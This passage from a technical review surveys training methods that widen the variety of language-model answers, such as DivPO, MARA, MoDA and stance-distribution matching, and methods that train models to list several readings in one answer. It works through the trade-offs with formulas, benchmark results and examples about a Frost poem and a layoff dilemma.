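Lanchantin and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B to describe random characters, each with a name, a birthplace and an occupation. The original model named more than 10% of its characters Astrid. DivPO improved diversity by up to 30% over the original model and up to 46% over DPO when both methods drew fresh answers throughout training. In story writing, it increased diversity by 75%, with win rates similar to those of standard methods.

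For the character descriptions, any answer in the right format counted as good, so no answer could be marked bad for being strange. But a reading of a poem may be rare because it is wrong, and the reward model has to score such readings lower. The developer sets how far below the top score an answer may fall, and a looser limit leaves more answers to choose from but admits weaker ones.

How rarity is measured also matters. Lanchantin and colleagues measured it by the model's own probabilities, word frequencies, or a language model's judgment. Under the first two measures, an oddly worded answer about praise could count as rarer than a plainly worded one about mockery. DivPO also can't choose a reading that never appears in the pool. A reading with a 2% share would be missing from about 13% of pools of 100 answers, so the method works best before a reading has nearly disappeared.

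### Controlling variety separately

The KL penalty in ordinary preference tuning does two jobs. It equals H(π, π₀) − H(π), where H(π) is the entropy of the tuned model's answers. H(π, π₀), the cross-entropy, is large when the tuned model gives answers that the starting model found unlikely. The single weight β therefore controls both how varied the model is and how closely it follows its starting point. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, gave the two parts separate weights:

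J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) + α H(π) − β H(π, π₀)

The ideal solution is

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) exp(r(y)/α)

and setting α = β gives the ordinary objective. In the 60/40 example with an even start, the odds after tuning are 1.5 to the power of 1/α. With β = 0.1, the praise reading's share is 98% at α = 0.1, 88% at α = 0.2 and 60% at α = 1, which matches the annotators.

A large α also evens out unequal starting probabilities. If the model gave the praise reading only 1% of the time before tuning, ordinary tuning with β = 1 would raise that to 1.5%. With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the share becomes 49%, because the exponent of 0.1 flattens the starting probabilities. But this also shrinks the gap between sensible answers and nonsense. An answer that was a million times less likely than another becomes only about four times less likely, before rewards are applied. The reward model then has to penalize nonsense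 that the starting model would almost never have written.

The experiments fit this prediction. Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral 7B and found that quality fell as α rose, with the best results between α = β and α = 1. They suggest that annotation noise is one reason, since a model that matches annotators' proportions also reproduces their mistakes.

Even so, the method damaged answers less than raising the temperature did. When asked for a story about a doctor, the DPO model kept naming her Amelia. At temperature 1.4, its stories contained strings of nonsense, while training with α = 0.2 varied the names and family relationships with much less damage. The method gave a better trade-off than temperature in all nine combinations of a diversity measure and a quality measure, and it beat all the other sampling methods in six. One of the diversity measures was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how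 far the answers disagreed, which is closer to measuring differences between readings than text distance is.

Users who ask only once may get a worse answer. On the hardest school mathematics problems, the method did 10% better than DPO when each model had 128 attempts, but DPO did best on easy and medium problems.

### Raising the reward for rare answers

GX-Chen and colleagues keep the usual objective and change the rewards of good answers. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), picks the good answer z that the starting model gives most often. Every answer y with a reward above a threshold then gets the new reward

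r(z) + β(ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y))

Answers that were rarer before training get larger bonuses, which in the ideal solution exactly cancel their low starting probabilities. If a model uses a common method nine times as often as a rare one to solve a problem, and β = 0.1, the rare method gets an extra 0.1 × ln 9, or 0.22, and ideal training makes the two methods equally likely.

They first trained a small model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. With ordinary training, all but one run collapsed to a single number. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often.

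Results for open-ended chat were weaker. Answers from the model with MARA fell into an average of 4.14 or 4.62 distinct classes, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 3.88 and 3.96 for two standard methods. The standard errors were about 0.25, so only the larger gain is much bigger than the noise. Embedding-based diversity didn't improve and stayed below the base model's. Quality stayed about the same, since training rewards were slightly lower than with the better standard method (15.3 to 15.4 against 15.6), but a separate reward model scored MARA's answers higher.

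MARA makes every text that passes the threshold equally likely, regardless of which ones the annotators preferred. In the 60/40 example, if both readings pass and each has one acceptable wording, the target becomes 50/50. If one reading has ten acceptable wordings and the other has one, the first would appear ten times as often.

Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by working with outcomes instead of texts. Their inverse probability scaling divides an outcome's reward by the share of samples that reach it. An outcome with share p and reward r contributes p × r/p = r to training, so its contribution no longer depends on how common it is. In the ideal solution, each outcome's share is proportional to its reward. On the grid with four equally rewarded regions, the scaled method reached all four and reduced the distance to the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. Sinha and colleagues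 also report less collapse on reasoning and molecule-design tasks, with performance at least as good as the baseline's.

Applying this to a poem would require a person or a judge model to sort the answers into readings during training. It would also require rewards with a meaningful zero. In the 60/40 example, the usual reward model determines only that the praise reading scores 0.41 more than the mockery reading. Rewards of 0.41 and 0 would produce only praise, 1.41 and 1 would produce 58/42, and 10.41 and 10 would produce 51/49, although all three pairs express the same preference. The method could also produce many weak answers. If one sound reading has a reward of 1 and ten misreadings have a reward of 0.1 each, half the answers would be misreadings.

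### Giving each role its own answer

The methods so far change how a model answers a plain question. MoDA, the method in *Forty Shades of Blue*, instead trains the model to vary its answers when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) assigns it a numbered role. During training, the model answers each request in six roles. Each answer earns a diversity reward equal to its distance from the most similar of the other five, so an answer that repeats another earns little diversity reward.

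Only answers that pass a quality gate can earn this reward. A reward model scores five answers by the original model to the same request, and the gate is

threshold = lowest score + a × (highest score − average score)

where a is a setting. The gate adapts to each request, since a score that is poor for an easy question may be good for a hard one. Separate penalties discourage excess length, switching languages and mentioning the role, all of which could make answers look different without adding ideas.

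When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model named 40 different shades and the original named 18. On the main tests, the trained model scored 0.48 for diversity, against 0.27 for the best DivPO model, and averaged 7 percentage points higher than that model on general ability. However, the diversity score and the training reward are both distances between sentence embeddings, so some of the large gain is to be expected. An effective-number measure also rose, from 2.9 to 4.4.

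Without a role number, the model gives its standard answer. This protects single answers to factual questions, but a student who asks a plain question about Frost still gets the default reading. To see other readings, she needs an application that asks her question under several roles and shows her the results. The roles have no fixed meaning, so role 3 might give an ironic reading of one poem and a biographical reading of another.

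### Setting the shares directly

Dierking and colleagues let a developer write down how often each perspective should appear. If p is the model's distribution over perspectives and q is the target, their objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ KL(p ‖ q)

where λ is the weight of the new penalty. Let π_R be the ideal model without this penalty and p_R its distribution over perspectives. The first two terms fall short of their maximum by β KL(π ‖ π_R), and that divergence splits into two parts:

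KL(π ‖ π_R) = KL(p ‖ p_R) + Σ p(s) KL(π(· | s) ‖ π_R(· | s)), summed over all perspectives s

The second part compares the answers within each perspective. The new penalty depends only on the perspectives' shares, so the best choice is to change those shares and leave the relative likelihoods of answers within each perspective as they were. If ordinary tuning made one mockery essay three times as likely as another, it is still three times as likely, and the model keeps what it learned about writing well.

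The ideal shares are a compromise between ordinary tuning and the target:

p*(s) ∝ p_R(s)^(1−w) q(s)^w, with w = λ/(λ + β)

In the 60/40 example with an even start and β = 0.1, ordinary tuning gives odds of 58 to 1 for the praise reading, compared with 1.5 to 1 for a 60/40 target. If the two penalties have equal weight, the new odds are the square root of 58 × 1.5, or about 9.3 to 1, and the praise reading's share falls from 98% to about 90%. Raising λ to 1 lowers the share to 68%. Matching the target exactly would lower the ordinary objective by about 0.10, which is small compared with the reward gap of 0.41 between the two readings.

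The next table compares the ideal solutions for β = 0.1 when 60% of annotators prefer the praise reading. It treats each reading as a single answer.

| Objective | Praise share, starting from 50% | Praise share, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF or DPO | 98% | 87% |
| Separate entropy weight, α = 0.2 | 88% | 72% |
| Separate entropy weight, α = 1 | 60% | 55% |
| MARA, if both readings count as good | 50% | 50% |
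| 60/40 target, λ = 0.1 | 90% | 76% |
| 60/40 target, λ = 1 | 68% | 63% |

The practical version, stance-distribution matching, departs from this theory. One judge model decides which questions concern the chosen dimension, and another rates each answer's stance from 1 to 7. Estimating the share of each stance separately for every question would take too many samples, so the method pools the ratings across questions. A model could then meet a 50/50 target by always taking one side on half of the questions and the other side on the rest. Dierking and colleagues argue that the pooled balance is what matters in practice, but thirty students who all ask about the same poem could still all get the same reading.

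The evaluation is preliminary, with two runs on one 8-billion-parameter model. In the first, the reward model favored career over relationships, while the target was a spread of views on authority. The share of default answers favoring career rose from 43% to 97%, and the divergence from the target on authority fell from 0.58 to 0.24. In the second run, the divergence on individualism fell only from 1.12 to 0.67, mainly because fewer answers were neutral. Both targets gave neutral answers no share, so an answer that presented both sides evenly would probably have counted against the model.

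*MaD-RL* (2026) similarly rewards a model for matching a known distribution. It estimates the model's distribution by counting samples in each category. One version of its reward breaks down mathematically if the model never produces a sample in a category that the target includes. A developer may therefore need to restore a reading that has disappeared completely by other means before balancing its share.

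### Who sets the proportions

Someone has to choose a target such as 60/40. Dierking and colleagues leave that choice to the developer and name it as a subject for future work. The other methods also favor particular proportions, even when they don't state a target.

One option is for the model to give each reading as often as a chosen population does. Fine-tuning on survey answers does this, as does the separate entropy weight at α = 1. The developer still has to choose the population, and readers who skimmed a poem count as much as those who studied it. Annotation-anchored training instead keeps the proportions in the pretraining data, which reflect what people publish more than what they believe.

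Another approach, used by MARA, is to give every acceptable answer an equal share of the probability. The dispute is then over the threshold for acceptability, because whoever sets it decides which views get a full share and which get none.

A third option is to protect whichever group the model serves worst. MaxMin-RLHF, a 2024 method by Chakraborty and colleagues, uses separate rewards for different groups of annotators and maximizes the lowest group's reward. Skobelev and colleagues summarize its motivation as the concern that a single reward may not represent a population with several distinct preferences. Suppose 60% of readers value only the praise reading of Frost and 40% value only the mockery reading. If a reader's own reading is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, and there is no KL penalty, the best policy is to give each reading half the time. That would still be true if the second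 group made up only 5% of readers, so the result depends heavily on how a developer divides people into groups. The method may also favor bland answers. If everyone values a noncommittal answer at 0.6, always giving that answer beats the 50/50 split, which is worth only 0.5 to each group.

The best choice seems to depend on the task. A simulated survey should match the population it simulates. For a poem, giving equal shares to the readings the text supports is easier to defend, because a reading's popularity isn't evidence for it. None of these choices suits moral advice well. If a model tells 60% of employees in the same position to keep a secret and 40% to reveal it, its answers match the population, but the advice each employee gets depends on chance.

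| Method | What changes | Proportions it favors | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on human answers | Supervised examples | Those of the people sampled | Needs many human answers |
| Spectrum Tuning | Supervised examples, with many outputs per task | Those in the data | Doesn't produce a chat assistant |
| Annotation-anchored training | Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning | Those of the pretraining data | Needs annotated pretraining data |
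| DivPO | Selection of preference pairs | No fixed target; favors rare good answers | Depends on how it measures quality and rarity |
| Separate entropy weight | Objective | The annotators', at α = 1 | Quality falls as α rises |
| MARA | Rewards of good answers | Equal for every good text | Favors readings with many wordings |
| Inverse probability scaling | Rewards of all outcomes | Proportional to reward | Needs sorted answers and a meaningful zero |
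| MoDA | Rewards and system prompt | No fixed target; separates the roles | Leaves the default answer narrow |
| MaxMin-RLHF | Rewards and objective | Whatever best serves the worst-served group | Depends on the grouping; may favor bland answers |
| Stance-distribution matching | Objective | Whatever the developer specifies | Pools questions; only preliminary tests |

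## Training a model to give several readings in one answer

An employee who asks a model once whether to warn her friend about his layoff gets only one sample, however varied the model's samples are. But one answer can set out both the case for warning him and the case for keeping the secret, and explain where the two differ. Lake and colleagues argue that tuned models already combine several answers into one, but on OvertonBench such answers failed to satisfy most of the opinion groups. Several researchers have therefore trained models specifically to give more than one reading in a single answer.

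### Rewarding complete lists without padding

*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, by Irina Saparina and Mirella Lapata, trains a model to list up to five interpretations of a request, each with its own answer. For example, someone might ask a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million. The budget could apply to both genres or only to thrillers, so the model should write two database queries and label each with its interpretation.

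The training data needs to contain only the valid answers, not the interpretations. A program matches the model's answers to the valid ones, using each at most once. If a request has several valid answers, the reward is recall, which is another name for coverage of the valid answers. If it has only one, the reward is precision:

precision = matched answers / answers given

Recall does not penalize extra answers, so a model trained only on recall would do best by always listing five. With precision alone, it would do best by giving only its safest answer, since one correct query gets a perfect score on the film request. Instead, using recall for ambiguous requests and precision for clear ones rewards the model for telling them apart.

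Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, on database requests and, separately, on questions about short passages. The table shows how often each version found every valid answer to an ambiguous request, and its precision on clear ones.

| Version | Databases: all answers found | Databases: precision when clear | Passages: all answers found | Passages: precision when clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
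| Prompt only | 3.8% | 18.8% | 45.5% | 40.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 58.8% | 74.7% | 20.3% | 70.6% |
| Both rewards | 74.1% | 74.7% | 61.0% | 40.7% |
| Both rewards, original data mix | 9.2% | 81.7% | 15.5% | 82.1% |

The last row shows how much the results depend on the mix of training examples. Clear questions far outnumbered ambiguous ones in the original data, so the researchers repeated the ambiguous ones until they made up three quarters of the total. Without this repetition, the model mostly gave single answers. The model trained on the rebalanced data was no more precise on clear passage questions than one given only a prompt, and more than half of its answers to those questions were wrong or unnecessary. Saparina and Lapata argue that listing too many interpretations is safer than silently choosing a wrong one. Their argument is good when a request is risky, but weaker for a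 tutor whose students may believe an invented reading.

The small model found every valid answer to 74% of the ambiguous database requests, compared with 18% for a much larger version of Qwen3 and 16% for GPT-5.4, both working from a prompt. But the small model had trained on similar requests. On a second set of databases, which it hadn't trained on, its lead over the larger Qwen3 narrowed to 49% against 38%.

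The experiment also confirms that repeated sampling is a poor substitute for a list. When the researchers drew ten answers to each plain database request from the untrained model, the answers never included all the valid queries for an ambiguous request.

### Lists with confidence scores

Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, trained models to reason once and then list a fixed number of answers, three in the main experiments. The reward is the number of listed answers that are correct, and a separate format reward discourages repeats. In a second version, the model also gives a confidence qᵢ for each of its K answers, and the reward is reduced by

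(1/K) Σ (qᵢ − cᵢ)²

where cᵢ is 1 if answer i is correct and 0 if it isn't. In one example, the model lists tuberculosis at 0.4, pneumonia at 0.3 and bronchitis at 0.3. If the first two are correct, the reward is 2 − (0.36 + 0.49 + 0.09)/3, or about 1.69. More confidence in those two and less in bronchitis would have earned more.

On medical cases with several plausible diagnoses each, a model trained on the basic set reward reached a coverage of 0.79, compared with 0.62 for three separate samples from a model trained to give one answer. Puri and colleagues define coverage as the share of listed answers that are correct, which is closer to precision as defined above. The list also used fewer tokens, 677 instead of 1,191.

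However, the accuracy of the top answer fell from 0.50 to 0.42. It also fell to 0.42 when the researchers prompted the single-answer model for a list, so the loss seems to come from listing rather than from the new training. Top-answer accuracy and coverage also seem to use different standards. The model tends to put its likeliest diagnosis first, yet 79% of all its diagnoses counted as correct and only 42% of the first ones did. Perhaps the top answer had to be the patient's actual condition, while coverage accepted any plausible diagnosis. On programming tasks, the accuracy of the top answer instead rose from 0.29 to 0.49.

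When a question has only one right answer, a model that has to list three must include at least two wrong ones. The model could mark these as doubtful with low confidence scores, but it didn't always do so. On trivia questions with some of the evidence removed, its three confidence scores tended to add up to 1, although the right answer was on the list less than 30% of the time. If it did the same with three readings of Frost's "The Road Not Taken", it would assign no probability to any other reading.

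### What could replace the answer key

The diagnoses and database queries come with answer keys, and a program can test code, but a poem has no answer key or test. To train a model on readings of Frost, a developer could collect reference readings from critics and ordinary readers and have a judge model match the trained model's readings to them. The judge would also have to check whether the lines quoted in an answer support its readings, so that a sound new reading doesn't fail because it isn't among the references.

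A dilemma has no text to check views against, so the reference views have to come from people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* requires that, before anyone claims Overton pluralism, people have supplied the viewpoints or confirmed that they are relevant or defensible. Otherwise, a model can seem pluralistic by adding views that nobody in the population holds.

An early system, *Modular Pluralism* (2024), gathered perspectives from six small models, each fine-tuned on news or social media from the political left, center or right. Each small model commented on the user's question, and a larger model summarized the comments in one answer. The evaluation used a dataset that lists values for each situation, and an entailment classifier checked how many of them appeared in the answer. The system covered 68.5% more of these values on average than the alternatives, and both human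 annotators and GPT-4 found its answers more pluralistic. Models that were only told to reflect diverse values often answered with a rigid "on one hand, on the other" template.

A developer can add a missing community to this system without retraining the large model. But the system has to run every small model on every question, and its default set represents only political leanings. People may not split along political lines over a dilemma about a promise to a manager.

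Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to give several perspectives in one answer. The model lists the perspectives and then summarizes them in prose. Training rewards it with up to 1.5 points for the share of reference perspectives it matches, up to 0.3 for the share of its own perspectives that are distinct, and up to 0.2 for format. The reference perspectives come from a dataset of social situations, where a language model wrote them and people reviewed them.

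An entailment classifier scored how well the answers expressed the reference perspectives. Qwen3-8B scored 47.2 after this training, while the original model scored 27.3 when prompted for several perspectives. GPT-5.4 with such a prompt and a version of *Modular Pluralism* both scored 39.2. On an automated version of OvertonBench, which starts from people's own views, the trained model no longer led GPT-5.4 (0.428 against 0.441), though it still beat the original Qwen3-8B (0.337). Some of its lead on the first test may therefore have come from learning which perspectives a language model tends to list.

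The reward also has no precision term. If a situation has five reference perspectives and the model lists all five plus five distinct ones it made up, it gets the full score for both coverage and distinctness.

*Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) objects that bare lists of opinions hide the social positions behind them. It proposes tying each view to a role with its own obligations. In the layoff dilemma, the roles might be the manager, the friend, and coworkers whose jobs depend on an orderly announcement.

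A developer could instead score answers on several criteria, without a reference list. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) found that the plain set reward soon stopped making lists more varied. They instead drew random weights for the criteria, scored the list by its best answer under those weights, and averaged over many draws. Suppose the criteria for the dilemma are loyalty to the friend and keeping the promise. "Warn him" scores 1 on loyalty and 0.2 on the promise, and "keep the secret" scores the reverse. A list with two versions of the same advice scores 0.6 on average, while a list with one of each scores 0.8.

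This method matched or beat the strongest single-score methods on tasks such as mazes, tool use and code, but the researchers didn't test it on interpretation. The method treats answers with equal scores on every criterion as identical. If the only criteria for Frost's poem were clarity and textual support, readings of it as praise and as mockery could score the same, and listing both would score no higher than listing one.

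### Asking instead of listing

Sometimes a short question is better than a list. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, trained a model to choose between guessing, listing several answers and asking the user what she meant. The prompt states the cost of a question, α, and the cost of each word, β. The reward is

accuracy − α × questions asked − β × words in the answer

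where accuracy runs from 0 to 100. One of their examples asks how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. If each is equally likely, a guess earns 50 on average, ignoring the cost of a short answer. If listing both takes ten extra words and β is 0.7, a list earns 93, while asking earns 80 with α at 20. At β = 5, as might suit a voice assistant, the list earns only 50 and the model should ask.

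The trained model, Gemma 2 9B, learned to respond to these penalties. It asked a question 55% of the time when questions carried no penalty and 18% of the time when each carried a 20-point penalty. Gemini 3 Flash, which was only prompted, listed several answers 67% of the time when the penalty per word was low and still did so 58% of the time when it was fifty times as high.

In these conversations, a second model played the user and always had one meaning in mind, but a student asking about Frost may not. When a user describes a dilemma, asking them a question can establish a missing fact but can't settle which value matters more.

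### One dilemma answered two ways

In the layoff case, where the friend is about to buy a house, a model that gives one verdict might answer:

> Keep the secret. Your manager trusted you, and the decision may still change.

With three readings and the fact most likely to decide between them, the answer might be:

> You could keep the secret, because you promised to and the plan may change. You could warn your friend, because he is about to take on a debt he may be unable to repay. Or you could tell your manager about the house and ask for permission to warn your friend. I'd find out whether he will sign before the company announces the layoffs. If the announcement comes first, he can still back out, so I'd keep the secret. If he will sign first, I'd talk to your manager today. If your manager says no, you will have to choose between keeping your promise and warning your friend.

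The longer answer still gives advice based on the timing in the easy case, and it includes a statement that the hard case depends on her values. A developer can test whether the model uses the deciding fact by adding it to the question. If the user says that her friend signs tomorrow, the model should no longer advise her simply to wait.

### What precision and coverage detect

Suppose the reference list for this dilemma contains the three readings above, and each reading can match only one item in an answer. The last row of the table is about a factual question with one right answer.

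| Answer | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The single verdict | 1 | 0.33 |
| All three readings | 1 | 1 |
| All three, plus "resign in protest" and "tell the whole office" | 0.6 | 1 |
| All three, with two of them repeated in other words | 0.6 | 1 |
| "It depends on what matters to you" | 0 | 0 |
| Two sides on whether her contract forbids telling him, when it plainly does | 0.5 | 1 |

Precision falls when a model invents alternatives, but it also falls when a model gives a defensible reading that is missing from the reference list. For example, the employee could also advise her friend to delay the purchase without saying why. This fourth reading is defensible, but it would lower precision to 0.75. A person should therefore review unmatched readings before a developer penalizes them.

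Answers can grow longer without adding readings if they repeat the same ones. When Fu and colleagues removed their reward for distinct perspectives, the model's answers kept getting longer during training, but coverage didn't improve. Counting repeats as unmatched prevents this, but three readings could still take a page each, so a developer also needs a penalty for each word, like the one Berant and colleagues use.

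A hedge like "it depends" scores zero on both measures if the judge requires a stated reading, but a lenient judge might give it credit for mentioning the right subjects. Models can mention a subject without giving the views people hold on it. In Majer and colleagues' study of book reviews, every model covered considerably fewer of people's perspectives than of their topics. So for a dilemma, the judge should check that each reading recommends something and gives a reason.

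False balance is harder to detect. Coverage misses it because the right position is still in the answer. Precision detects it only on questions with a known answer, so the training data has to include some of those questions. Neither measure detects an answer that gives a weak but reasonable view as much space as a strong one. To detect this, a developer would have to compare the space each view gets with the evidence for it. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) found almost no false balance when three models answered science questions from skeptical users, and Llama asserted the scientific consensus more strongly to skeptics. But nobody had trained those models to list views, and a reward for coverage could change their behavior.

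User approval can't replace these checks. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 7,434 Americans rate answers about 20 divisive political issues on a scale equivalent to 0 to 1. Answers favoring the rater's side averaged about 0.75, and answers favoring the other side just under 0.5. Answers with a paragraph for each side averaged 0.68 among people on the more conservative side of an issue and 0.69 among those on the more liberal side, so raters approved of balanced answers only slightly less than answers favoring their own side. Few people disliked the two-sided answers, but participants criticized them for false balance more often than they criticized the models' default answers for it. One participant objected that there "are not two sides" to the question of school vouchers. Reasonable people disagree about vouchers, so that complaint shows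 only that the participant didn't want to hear the other side.
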